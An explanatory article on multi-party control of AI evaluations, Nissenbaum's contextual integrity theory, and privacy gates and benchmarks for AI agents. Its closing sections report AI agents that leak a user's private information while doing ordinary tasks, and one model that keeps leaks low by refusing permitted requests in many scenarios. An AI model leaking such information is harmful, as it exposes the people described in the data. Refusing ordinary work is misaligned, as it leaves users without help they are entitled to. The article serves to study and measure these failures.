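# Flow governance and multi-party control over computations on AI models and data

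## What flow governance means

Flow governance is the part of an information-sharing arrangement that determines who must agree before anyone uses sensitive information, and who may change those terms later. The idea comes from research on privacy technology and applies to medical records as much as to AI. A problem in testing AI models illustrates its purpose.

A company and an outside evaluator both want to test the company's model on questions the evaluator has written. The company will not hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a full copy can run it. The evaluator will not hand over the questions, because the company might train on them, on purpose or by accident, and the score would then mean little. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that high-stakes external tests used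 to require one side to accept the risk of sharing.

Both worries have some basis. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models examined. They also know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights just to keep a set of questions secret. A contract or a promise not to log the questions helps, but the evaluator still has to trust the company to prevent leaks. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people often overlook evaluators' privacy, and that weak privacy makes evaluators' independence and results harder to trust.

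### Copies and overseers

The standoff arises from the copy problem, a term Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. Once the sender has shared a copy of information, the recipient controls its use. A court may punish misuse later, but nothing technical prevents it. So the owner of useful and sensitive information has to weigh the benefit of sharing it against everything the recipient might do with it.

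Having a neutral third party run the test leads to the recursive oversight problem, in which each new overseer could misuse what it sees and so needs an overseer too. If the company and the evaluator both sent their secrets to a laboratory they trust, the laboratory could run the test and report the score, but it would also hold the weights and the questions and could misuse either.

The 2020 paper gives the name structured transparency to the general aim of allowing one use of information and no other. It breaks the aim into five properties:

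- Input privacy lets someone process information without being able to see it.
- Output privacy stops the recipient of a result from working backwards to the information that went in.
- Input verification lets the recipient check that the information came from a source it trusts.
- Output verification lets the recipient check how the result came about, for instance that the agreed computation produced it.
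- Flow governance gives each party with a stake in how the information is used a guarantee that others will use it only as agreed.

In the test, input privacy protects the weights and the questions while the program runs. Output privacy limits what the evaluator can infer about the weights from the answers. Verification matters because a company could secretly substitute a better-behaved model. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of risk the edit problem, in which whoever stores a thing can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell.

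Trask and colleagues (2020) point out in their account of flow governance that a flow's other four properties do not determine who has the authority to modify it. Somebody will need that authority, because software has bugs, members leave and people lose keys, and an arrangement that nobody can alter will fail the first time one of these things happens. But anyone with that authority could also use it to undo the guarantees.

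The paper's examples of flow governance are much older than computers. In escrow, a third party holds an asset until the agreed conditions come about. An executor carries out a will when its author can no longer step in. A safety-deposit box with several keys opens only when the keyholders come together. Escrow agents and executors are still single overseers, with law and reputation to restrain them, so they leave the recursive oversight problem where it was. The deposit box goes some way towards solving it, because no keyholder can open the box alone. (The paper also compares flow governance to posting a letter in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows. That picture fits less well, since it puts one person in charge, and the hard cases have several people with a claim.)

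### Keys, code and rules

Parties can share control of a key or other secret, of the code that runs, or of the rules for changing either. It is easy to share one of these and leave the rest with a single party.

Secret sharing is the standard way to share control of a key. It splits a secret into shares and gives them to different holders. Enough shares together recover the secret, and fewer reveal nothing about it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key. A device accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and then destroys the key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to sign a cheque.

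The arrangement depends on that last step because, if the device kept the key, whoever controlled the device could from then on sign cheques alone, without the cards. Joint control of a key can therefore fail when the key is used, through the code that handles it.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. The protocols usually work on shares of the inputs throughout, without rebuilding the secret. *Privacy enhancing technologies* (2023), guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, gives the example of three organisations that spend £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000. They learn that their average spending is £15,000 without any of them seeing what another spent.

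Control of code can also rely on hardware. An enclave is a hardware-protected environment designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its memory. Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software the enclave is running. With both, two parties who distrust each other can agree on a program, check remotely that the enclave is running it, and only then send in their secrets. In 2024, the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested such an arrangement. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that each could approve or deny every necessary computation. The model and the questions were already public, so the trial tested the procedure without risking real secrets.

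Approval of a computation protects data only to the extent that the approver has reviewed the code. Trask and colleagues point out in their 2026 report that an enclave running code an outsider cannot inspect might copy the outsider's data out. The hardware also has limits. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), judges enclave technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks.

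Flow governance also includes rules about who may replace the approved program, admit a new member or lower the number of approvals required. Suppose that the company and the evaluator must both approve every program, but the company's engineers alone can update the software that counts the approvals. The evaluator then has a veto only for as long as the engineers choose. Problems with updates can also arise without bad faith. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an announcement from OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the software for the 2024 trial, lists among the practical problems what happens when several organisations update their versions at different times and still want to work together.

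### Thresholds and vetoes

Multi-party control requires deciding how many of the parties must agree. Shamir starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their papers so that any six of them, but no fewer, can open the cabinet. This would take 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. With secret sharing, each scientist instead holds one share, which is no larger than the secret.

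The general form is the k-of-n threshold, in which any k of the n parties can act together and fewer than k cannot. Any n−k+1 parties can therefore block an action by refusing, because only k−1 parties remain. The table assumes that each party holds one share.

| Rule | Parties needed to act | Parties enough to block | Parties the group can lose and still act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
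| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The number of members needed to act is also the number who must collude, or secretly cooperate against the others, to misuse what the group holds. By that measure 5-of-5 is the safest rule in the table, but it is also the easiest to halt. If one member refuses, goes bankrupt or loses a share, the group cannot act, and a lost share destroys the secret permanently if the group has no other copy of it. Shamir wrote in 1979 that cooperation by mutual consent sounds ideal, but each member's veto "can paralyze the activities of the group". The company and the evaluator are in the 2-of-2 row, so each can end the test and cannot be outvoted.

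The middle rows offer less of that protection but more resilience. Under 3-of-5, if a fire destroys two shares and a thief copies two of the remaining three, the owners can still recover the secret but the thief cannot. However, two members who object can no longer stop the other three.

A threshold is a number of shares, however, and shares need not match people or independent interests. In one version of the cheque scheme, the company's president holds three shares and can sign alone. If three subsidiaries of one firm each hold a share in a 3-of-5 scheme, that firm has full control. The ICO warns of a less visible case, in which supposedly separate parties run on the same infrastructure, and recommends access controls, audits and contracts to prevent collusion.

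Membership matters just as much. Shamir's method allows new shares without any change to the old ones, so long as k stays the same, which is convenient when an executive joins the company. But adding three members to a 3-of-5 group makes it 3-of-8. Blocking then takes six parties instead of three, and the three newcomers can act without any of the founders. Whoever decides on admissions can therefore weaken everyone else's veto without stealing a key or changing the code, so a careful group requires a threshold of members to approve admissions too. OpenMined's *Structured Transparency Continued*, a lesson from an online course, describes thresholds that can cover running a computation, decrypting a result or adding a shareholder.

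The same lesson slightly overstates its case when it presents splitting information among several holders, each with a veto, as a genuine solution to the problem of who watches the overseer. The split removes the single overseer who sees everything, but people must still judge whether enough of the holders would collude, which depends on who owns them, who pays them and who can threaten them. Cryptography can't make that judgement for them, though most people would find it easier than deciding whether to trust one laboratory completely.

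Methods for sharing keys are now mature enough to compare formally. The US standards body NIST has called for public submissions of threshold schemes, each with a technical specification, open-source code and a performance report. This process can show which schemes work as their designers intend, but it does not cover who should hold the shares.

### Why input privacy does not settle who decides

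Even if the technology works perfectly and nobody can see the weights or the questions while the test runs, the evaluator could submit a program that outputs the weights, and so obtain a copy. Somebody therefore has to decide which programs may run and which outputs may leave. The ICO makes the narrower technical point that enclaves protect data during a computation but give no output privacy unless the code inside provides it. The spending example has the same weakness if only two organisations take part, since each can double the average and subtract its own figure to get the other's.

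Encryption can also leave one party in sole control. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on data it cannot read, which is a very pure form of input privacy. But the OpenMined lesson classes its simple form as unilateral governance, because only the holder of the private key controls the information. A private use can also be harmful. Trask and colleagues in 2020 imagine someone who trains an algorithm on people's online activity under flawless encryption and then uses what it learns to manipulate them.

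A privacy system can keep every secret and still let the owner of an AI system block the test. Beers and Toner note that in OpenMined's deployments up to early 2025, the owners could approve or deny every research question. This veto protects against misuse, but it also lets owners turn down awkward questions, and it can't make a reluctant owner take part. Beers and Toner therefore look to the law, citing a proposed US act that would require social media companies to supply information to researchers whose projects a federal agency has vetted.

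Some people have a stake in a computation but no share of control over it, such as the patients in a dataset and the public that will live with a model. Bluemke and colleagues suggest giving funding bodies, or groups that safeguard the rights of vulnerable people, a say over especially sensitive models, so that research goes ahead only when several parties approve. They also suggest that an AI company might share control of a model with an outsider, who would then know how and when the company uses it. Whether any of these people should have a say is not a technical question. The 2020 definition refers to parties with "concern/standing" but does not specify who has it. The paper leaves the choice of goals to others and raises the question "ideal for whom?" about any supposedly ideal flow. It refers readers to contextual integrity for an account of which flows are appropriate. In this theory,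 by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, privacy means that information flows in line with the norms of its social context.

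## Contextual integrity as a test of appropriate information flow

Contextual integrity began with the question of why people object to surveillance in public places, where, on the usual view, they have no privacy to lose. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that the leading theories of privacy handled this case badly. As a benchmark, she proposed instead that anyone who gathers or passes on information should do so in a way that suits the context and follows its norms. She developed this idea in a 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, and has revised the theory several times since.

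Nissenbaum's 2004 article builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea of spheres of justice. Walzer held that each sphere of social life, such as medicine, politics or the market, has its own standards for who should get what. He considered it a kind of tyranny to use success in one sphere to take the goods of another, as when a rich person buys a court verdict. Nissenbaum applies this idea to information. If a patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem and an employer then buys the record, the employer has used money to take the information out of the sphere in which the patient gave it. The article accordingly calls public surveillance, which includes the use of shopper cards, an injustice and even tyranny.

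### What the theory rejects

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) argues that an appropriate flow of information involves no loss of privacy. Americans must report their earnings to the tax authority, and clients expect lawyers to disclose their qualifications, but neither disclosure is a loss of privacy that some other benefit has to outweigh. She objects to the common view that privacy means secrecy because it would put privacy in conflict with almost everything useful, since most useful activities require information to move.

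The tax example is also a problem for the definition of privacy as control over information about oneself, because taxpayers are required to provide theirs. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, says that this definition mistakes one part of the right to privacy for the whole. The subject's control is one condition under which information may pass, and others include confidentiality, legal duty and sale.

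Nissenbaum also rejects a fixed line between public and private information. Putting court files online lets far more people read them, with far less effort, though an official might say that nothing has changed because anyone could already read the paper files at the courthouse. Defenders of street cameras similarly argue that any passer-by could see the same thing. Nissenbaum answers that people can see a passer-by looking at them but can't see who is watching through a camera.

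### The five parameters

To compare flows in this way, she describes each one by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle. In her 2015 example of a mortgage application, the applicant is the subject, a credit bureau is the sender and the bank is the recipient. The information type is the contents of a credit report, and the transmission principle is that the applicant has signed a waiver.

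The transmission principle is the least familiar of the five. Nissenbaum compares it to a sluicegate. It can be elaborate. A parent may have to consent on a child's behalf, or the police may have to show a judge probable cause to get a warrant. Rules that require several parties to approve a computation are also transmission principles.

None of the five parameters can substitute for another. When the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data that Facebook had gathered, people were angry that nobody had asked the users, but Nissenbaum notes that they were also angry about who had received the data. She cites two large surveys she ran with Kirsten Martin as evidence that people care about all five parameters. When a description of a flow omits one, people make different assumptions about it. A question such as "may hospitals share health data?" therefore cannot be answered without specifying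 with whom, about whom and on what terms.

### Judging a flow

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2025), a set of lecture slides that reuses the 2004 title, gives the current procedure. An evaluator describes the flow by all five parameters, looks for a norm that covers it and checks whether the flow conforms. The norm may be in a law or a professional code. If it is unwritten, surveys can help find it. A typical survey question is whether a professor may tell the department chair about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent.

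*A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) illustrates the steps with a medical example. Patients accept that their doctor may share details with specialists as needed, but they would be dismayed to learn that the doctor had sold the same details to a marketing company. The subject, sender and information type are the same in both flows, but the recipient and transmission principle differ. The sale departs from an entrenched norm, which creates a presumption against it.

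It is only a presumption, because new flows are sometimes better than the ones they replace. Nissenbaum (2007) complained that many philosophical theories of privacy are of little use in deciding when this is so, because the disputed practices usually bring some benefit too, and the theories leave the stakeholders to fight over the outcome. Her method compares the old flow with the new one in three layers.

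The evaluator starts with the interests of the people affected. In the example, the marketing company gains customers, while patients risk embarrassment or discrimination. The evaluator then considers moral and political values, such as fairness and autonomy, including whether the people harmed are also the people who benefit. The last layer, and the distinctive part of the theory, is the purposes of the context itself. Patients who fear that their details will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or stay away. Their health suffers, and so may other people's if the disease is infectious. This counts against the sale even if the marketing company would gain more than the patients would lose.

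By the same reasoning, Nissenbaum accepts that doctors may have to report infectious diseases to public health officials regardless of the patient's wishes, because stopping an outbreak is also a purpose of medicine.

Researchers often stop before this stage. In *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research*, Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) found that analytical studies in human-computer interaction mostly identify which flows people consider appropriate and rarely use the full framework to evaluate them. Such studies are useful for showing what people expect, but those expectations can be unjust or out of date.

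### The theory in logic

In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, put part of the theory into temporal logic. Statements in this logic can refer to earlier and later times, so they can express information norms such as requiring a patient's consent before a disclosure or requiring a hospital to inform somebody after it.

The formalisation has positive norms, which say that a message may pass if some condition holds, and negative norms, which say that it may pass only if some condition holds. A message is acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and it satisfies every negative norm that applies. Writing φ⁺ for positive norms and φ⁻ for negative ones, with ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and", the rule is:

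(φ⁺₁ ∨ … ∨ φ⁺ₙ) ∧ (φ⁻₁ ∧ … ∧ φ⁻ₘ)

In *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, Datta, Blocki and colleagues illustrate both kinds of norm with examples from HIPAA, the US health privacy law. A positive norm lets a hospital disclose health information for treatment. A negative norm requires the patient's authorisation before anyone discloses psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. So if a psychiatrist sends such notes to another clinic for treatment, the positive norm permits the disclosure, but it still violates the negative norm unless the patient has authorised it or an exception applies.

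They also give a complete formula for a simplified policy. In slightly lighter notation than theirs, it is:

send(a, b, m, t) ∧ about(m, q, k) → ¬health(k) ∨ [doctor(b, q, t) ∧ treatment(m)] ∨ ∃t′ < t: consent(q, a, b, k, t′)

Suppose that a sends b a message m at time t, and that m contains information of type k about a person q. The policy applies only if k is health information. It then requires either that b is q's doctor at time t and the message is for treatment, or that q consented earlier to a's sending b this information. The policy uses all five parameters. The two conditions are alternative transmission principles, although the first also restricts who the recipient can be.

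A computer can check some of this from records, such as whether b was q's doctor on a given date and whether q had signed a consent form, but not whether the message was really for treatment. Datta and colleagues therefore let each basic statement be true, false or unknown. Their program checks as much of a policy as the logs allow and returns the rest to be checked against later records or by a human auditor. What remains can be important, since one HIPAA rule depends on whether a hospital suspects that a patient died because of a crime.

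The *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016) notes another early limit. The 2006 work could express norms about all patients and all messages, but it could enforce only norms written in a simpler logic without such general statements. Later work overcame much of this limit, and Datta and colleagues report formalising the whole HIPAA privacy rule and the US law on financial privacy.

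The rule is also stricter than the theory in that it rejects any message not covered by a positive norm, because the first bracket is then false. Nissenbaum counts a flow as appropriate if it conforms to the norms "or at least" does not contravene them, so her theory can allow a flow that nobody has thought about before. Refusing by default is probably the better choice for a computer that controls access to medical records, but it would be a poor way to judge new technology in general.

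### A cancer-registry pilot

*Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), a post from the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), describes a flow in enough detail to test. England's National Disease Registration Service and the US National Cancer Institute want to study very rare childhood tumours. Some affect fewer than two children per million each year, so a single country has too few cases for good statistics. Exporting patients' records is slow and costly, and sometimes impossible.

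In the pilot, software simultaneously runs an approved script on the records inside each organisation's firewall, and only totals and similar summaries leave. An enclave, whose code both sides can check by attestation, decrypts the two sets of summaries and adds them together, so neither side sees the other's figures. The system then adds random noise to each combined figure and hides any result below five.

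| Parameter | Exporting the records | The pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Children with rare tumours | The same |
| Sender | The registry that holds the records | Both registries |
| Recipient | Researchers abroad | Researchers working with both registries |
| Information type | Records of individual patients | Combined statistics, with noise and without small numbers |
| Transmission principle | A specially negotiated legal agreement | Approved scripts only, combined only by attested code |

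Two of the technical controls are clearly transmission principles. Information may pass only in answer to an approved script, and only through the agreed code in the enclave. Adding noise and withholding totals below five mainly change the information type, since the researchers receive an approximate total instead of a record. The distinction isn't sharp, because requiring a total of at least five is also a condition on the flow.

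With only two registries, an analyst can use the same subtraction that exposed a figure in the ICO's spending example. If England has three cases and the published total is twelve, an English analyst can infer that the US has about nine, and only the noise keeps that inference from being exact. GDS gives the strength of the noise as ε = 1 for each figure, so adding or removing one patient changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. For a simple count, noise at this level usually shifts the answer by less than two. The protection weakens as researchers run more queries, though, and if the system answered the same query many times with fresh noise, the average would come close to the true number. Somebody therefore has to govern how many queries run, as well as which ones.

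GDS says that the pilot's permitted queries resemble those researchers often run on a single country's data, so the main change is that the pilot combines figures from two countries. Families could get more accurate prognoses. The main risk is that a small count might identify a particular child, and the cut-off and the noise both reduce that risk. Better treatment is a central purpose of medicine, and patients have less reason to fear a flow of approximate totals than a flow of records. On these facts, the presumption in favour of the older practice looks fairly easy to overcome.

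GDS also reports that the English registry finished the approval process in roughly two months, which typically takes more than a year for international projects. GDS expected the first real statistics towards the end of 2025, so the post is better evidence about approvals than about research results.

### Existing norms and slow drift

Nissenbaum calls her approach conservative, since it presumes in favour of entrenched norms. She defends this presumption by arguing that an entrenched norm usually reflects a settled compromise among many interests. Critics reply that norms often survive because they suit powerful people. She accepts that this may be so and hopes the three-layer evaluation will expose such cases, since it applies to old practices as well as new ones.

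That reply is reasonable as long as someone carries out the evaluation. But people normally evaluate a practice because it has departed from a norm, and some bad practices never do. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's worry that technology may reinforce existing injustices without breaking an entrenched norm, and so escape notice.

Diamantis, a legal scholar, predicts that if courts adopted the theory as law, companies would erode privacy in small steps. If a judge wrongly blocks a company's use of data, the company can change the practice slightly and try again. If the judge wrongly allows it, people get used to it, and it becomes the norm against which later judges measure the next step. Individuals can't easily force a second hearing, so mistakes against privacy tend to last longer than mistakes in its favour.

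Nissenbaum recognized the danger of drift in 2010. Diamantis quotes her book's admission that the framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice", along with her hope that robust social structures will stop the slide. Diamantis goes a little too far in claiming that the theory has no way back to earlier norms, because its evaluation can condemn even an entrenched norm. Still, that hope is a weak safeguard against a company willing to change norms gradually. Diamantis suggests banning a few practices outright, such as facial recognition in public spaces, however accustomed to them people become. This would make the theory less tied to context, but probably not by much.

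### New and overlapping contexts

Some flows have no obvious norm. In 2011 Nissenbaum argued that "online" is not a context of its own, because people use the internet to bank, worship, shop and see doctors, and that the norms of those activities should still apply online. She compared using a search engine to doing research in a library, where readers expect librarians to keep their borrowing records confidential.

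Diamantis shows that the library comparison can also count against privacy. The local library in Iowa City required a driving licence to issue a card, so if Google is like a library, perhaps it may demand one before every search. The example is slightly mischievous, but it shows that the verdict depends heavily on which features of the old context an evaluator carries over.

By 2019 Nissenbaum had loosened the method, accepting that many new practices have no useful precedent and that an evaluator can describe the flow and then directly assess the interests, values and purposes involved. A requirement that people identify themselves before every search would then be judged on its merits, and it would probably fail because it would deter people from looking things up. The drawback is that judgments about the newest cases depend entirely on this assessment, which is the most disputed part of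 the theory.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply when contexts overlap. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) points out that the 2006 formalisation assumes explicit norms, familiar contexts and definite roles, all of which social networks lack. A message to a colleague who is also a friend might fall under the norms of work or of friendship. In her book, Nissenbaum denied that social networks form a new context with its own rules, and said she could think of no way to settle conflicts between contexts except case by case, which gives system designers little guidance.

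Nissenbaum herself has pointed out another gap. Norms apply to information that means something, such as a diagnosis or a salary, but mouse clicks and raw GPS coordinates seem to mean nothing until someone draws an inference from them. She wrote in 2019 that such data fall entirely outside the norms. Some scholars have since concluded that AI can infer anything from anything, which would make it pointless to protect particular types of information. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) reply that many such claims rest on forcing complex ideas to fit poor data. Their stronger reply is that information type is only one parameter, so norms can still restrict who receives an inference and for what purpose, however accurate the inference is.

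### Who speaks for a context

In 2012 the White House proposed a consumer right to have companies use personal data in ways consistent with the context in which people provided it. Several companies welcomed the plan, and some took "context" to mean their own business model. Nissenbaum warned that this reading would let a company make any use of data appropriate by building a business on it. She argued that a context is a social sphere, such as health care or education, with purposes that no single company sets. To find its norms, she would consult people who know the field before consulting privacy specialists.

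Diamantis doubts that a neutral judge could take her side so easily. People who search on Google may see themselves as researchers, while Google may see them as customers, and advertisers and website owners will have their own views. The judge must also weigh freedom, efficiency, security, wealth and democracy, with no ranking among them. Diamantis expects this uncertainty to favour whoever can afford the better lawyers, usually the company.

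Proponents of contextual integrity have only a partial answer. In 2019 Nissenbaum called a context's purposes its most important feature and often its most contentious. People who agree that medicine should reduce illness may still disagree about whether prevention matters more than cure. In a 2023 project note, *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, Tschantz and Nissenbaum report progress on deriving norms from a context's purpose but say that more work is needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes. In *Adaptively Regulating Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Benthall proposes that regulators state which social goods are at stake, model how information flows affect them, and revise the model as evidence comes in. Someone would still have to choose the purposes, but the choice would be public.

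Perhaps a better defence is that judges need not do the balancing at all. HIPAA contains norms with all five parameters, and most of them are precise enough for a computer to check in part. If legislators weigh the purposes beforehand and write the result into law, a court can apply the rule without first asking what medicine is for. Companies would lobby the legislators, but patients' groups can too, and neither side would have to win the same argument again in every case.

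Diamantis does not claim that any rival theory is better, and allows that contextual integrity may be the best available. A rule based on consent is easier to apply, since a company that never disclosed a practice has clearly broken it, but such a rule can consistently give the wrong answer. Nissenbaum argued in 2011 that consent to privacy notices means little, because people don't read detailed ones and short ones leave out the details that matter.

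### Agreed flows and appropriate flows

Trask and colleagues divide the design of an information flow into ends and means. The designers of a voting system might choose as their end that everybody should learn the result and nobody should learn how anyone else voted. The secret ballot is a means to that end.

Nissenbaum's account of which information flows are appropriate doesn't perfectly fit structured transparency's account of how to achieve them. Her theory concerns personal information, whereas structured transparency covers any sensitive information, including a model's weights, which have no obvious subject. Her questions about interests, values and purposes still apply to weights, but there may be no entrenched norm to start from. The parties who share control of a computation also decide how someone will use information, but use is not one of her five parameters. In 2019 Nissenbaum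 said she was increasingly persuaded to add it, partly because a company can get round limits on a flow by buying the company that holds the data. Shared control has the same gap, since if two keyholders merge, one party controls both keys.

Joint approval is a means to appropriate information flow, but does not guarantee it. In Nissenbaum's terms, "only if both registries approve" is a transmission principle, and it does not fix the other parameters of the flow. Suppose that the two cancer registries agreed to let a life insurer run survival queries through the same enclave and with the same noise. Both registries would keep their vetoes and have a guarantee that the insurer could use the data only as agreed. But the recipient and the purpose would be different, and parents might become wary of tests whose results could raise the price of a child's insurance. The flow could be inappropriate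 even though everyone except the families had approved it. Giving more parties a veto would not help if every party with one stood to gain from the deal.

So approval by all the parties does not make a flow appropriate when the people described by the data are not among them. This doesn't mean that each of those people needs a veto. Nissenbaum says that the subject's consent may be neither necessary nor sufficient. It is sometimes unnecessary, as with reports of infectious disease. As for sufficiency, she observed in 2011 that patients sign consent forms for operations they barely understand. In her view, this works because they can rely on doctors' training, certification and professional codes. GDS's account of the pilot likewise attributes the checks to information governance teams and security reviewers, and does not describe patients approving individual queries.

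In such cases, absent people are protected mostly by rules that the parties cannot waive. In the 2006 logic, the joint approval requirement and the legal limits on the use of patients' data are all negative norms, and a message must satisfy every one of them. If the parties write and enforce every norm, they can agree to drop the ones that protect other people. Someone with a duty to the patients, such as a regulator or a patients' organisation, therefore needs either a share in the approval or the power to stop the computation from outside.

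## Contextual integrity in software for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read someone's email, search an organisation's files or send messages. Almost everything it does moves information. The two cancer registries could approve each script before it ran, but nobody can approve every message that an agent writes in a day. Developers have therefore tried to build the norms of contextual integrity into the software. In some systems, people write the norms beforehand and a simple program applies them, while in others a language model judges each flow as it arises.

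### How often agents break the norms

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested what fifteen agents disclose when nobody is trying to trick them. Their benchmark, AgentCIBench, has 117 scenarios, each with a fictional user's messages, calendar, to-do list and other apps. The user asks the agent to do something ordinary, such as send someone a status update. Each scenario lists items that the agent's output must include and items that it must leave out, and the agent can see both kinds of item. A single forbidden item in the output counts as a leak. A program searches for the items by matching text, and a language model looks for paraphrases.

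Twelve of the fifteen agents leaked in more than half of the scenarios, and the average leak rate was 67.9%. How well an agent did the task was a poor predictor of how often it leaked. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything it should have in 96.6% of scenarios but leaked in 98.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 included everything in 81.2% and leaked in 13.7%. An agent can also get a low leak rate by refusing to help. GPT-5.4 leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused to help in 41.9% and leaked in 32.4% of the rest.

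These figures are more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often they leak in ordinary use, because Goel and Gurevych built the scenarios with a search that favoured ones where other models leaked. They also had two of the agents operate the apps on screen. In one of these runs, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and message Nora the remaining tasks. Claude sent all twelve, including ones about the plumber and the vet, and the benchmark counted this as a violation. A tactful human assistant would probably have left out the vet task. But the user had asked for the remaining tasks, so the verdict depends on a norm from the benchmark rather than the user.

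Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) defined the norms more carefully in AgentCIScope, a set of 936 tasks in 11 applications such as Gmail and Slack. For each task, a language model drafts a contract stating which information must not reach whom, using a fixed list of 39 information types. The model then plays three people, one strict about privacy, one pragmatic and one relaxed, and an item stays protected only if all three object to its disclosure. A further check compares the contract with the text of a privacy law, such as HIPAA or the EU's GDPR. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks an agent to email a hiring manager an update on candidates. The agent finds a background-check note about an applicant's 2017 misdemeanour and includes it in the email.

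A language model scores each run by comparing the agent's actions with the contract, and it must identify what leaked, where it went and at which step. Each of the twelve agents paired one of eight models with one of four frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in the Claude Code framework and 43.6% in OpenClaw. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in Google's framework, leaked on 94.4%. All twelve agents completed more than 93% of the tasks. A single run without a leak was weak evidence of safety, since over five runs Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks. Guo and colleagues made the tasks harder than ordinary work by rewording requests to tempt the agents and keeping only tasks on which another agent had leaked.

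Agents leaked credit card details 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. Part of that gap may come from the norms, because a person who checked the contracts for 50 tasks agreed with 94.3% of the protected items but thought that hotel staff could reasonably receive some of a guest's preferences. The agreement of the three characters also provides less assurance than it seems to, because one model plays them all, much like a 3-of-3 rule in which one firm owns all three shares.

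### Privacy Conductor

*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) takes the decision away from the language model. The system is for organisations whose staff use an AI assistant to search internal documents. The assistant can't open the document store itself. Every request goes through a gate called the Conductor, which applies the rules of a Policy Authority (a person, a group or a piece of legislation).

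Two fields in each document's label determine access. One is a sensitivity tier, such as "financial" or "clinical_sensitive", and the other is a list of the roles that may receive the document. The authority also keeps a list of which patients each staff member is responsible for.

Suppose that a nurse asks the assistant to summarise a patient's recent care. A search component finds a lab report, a mental health assessment and a billing statement, but passes only their identifiers to the gate. For each document, the gate checks the following in order and refuses at the first failure:

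1. The nurse has an active role.
2. That role carries authority in the current context. (A doctor acting as an administrator would fail here.)
3. The document's label lists the role.
4. If the document is about a person and its tier requires an assignment, the nurse is responsible for that person.

The gate allows the lab report if the patient is one of the nurse's own. It refuses the mental health assessment, whose label lists only doctors, and the billing statement, whose label lists only billing staff. The system then fetches the lab report, and the assistant writes its summary from that alone. Rewording the question would not expose the other documents, because the gate's decision doesn't depend on the question and the assistant never receives those documents. The order of the steps also matters, because if the system ranked documents by their contents before the gate checked them, the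 ranking itself could reveal something about those contents.

The design covers the five parameters of contextual integrity somewhat unevenly. The sender is always the document store, and the gate uses the checks on role and assignment in place of a separate test for the transmission principle.

To test the gate, Thornton and colleagues invented a clinic with 105 documents and 24 people and tried every combination of person and document. The gate permitted 259 of the 2,520 flows and refused the rest, exactly as the policy required. This shows that they programmed the gate correctly, but not whether the policy was good.

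### Labels from a language model

Labelling documents by hand takes time, so an organisation might have a language model do it. Thornton and colleagues tested this with six models, one of them in two settings. Each model received the documents' titles, types and contents, along with a short guide to the tiers and roles. The models chose the right tier for 78–86% of the documents but the exact list of roles for only 23–80%. With these labels, the gate released 9 to 64 flows that the original policy refused, and refused 26 to 100 that the policy allowed.

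The models were also inconsistent. When each one labelled the same documents five times from an identical prompt, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed. Taking a majority vote across the five rounds did not reliably help. For Claude Sonnet 5, the vote led to 66 wrongful releases, more than any single round.

Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's contents show how sensitive it is but not who should receive it. For instance, somebody at the clinic has to decide whether nurses may read discharge summaries. That seems right, although the accuracy figures rest on one person's labels, and a human clerk with the same short guide might also have got many of the lists wrong. The instability is better evidence because it doesn't depend on whose labels are correct.

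They also asked the models directly about 214 disclosures from HIPAA court cases. The most accurate model matched the court-based answer 87.8% of the time, but it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures the law prohibits. A model that never prohibited anything and got everything else right would have scored about 91%.

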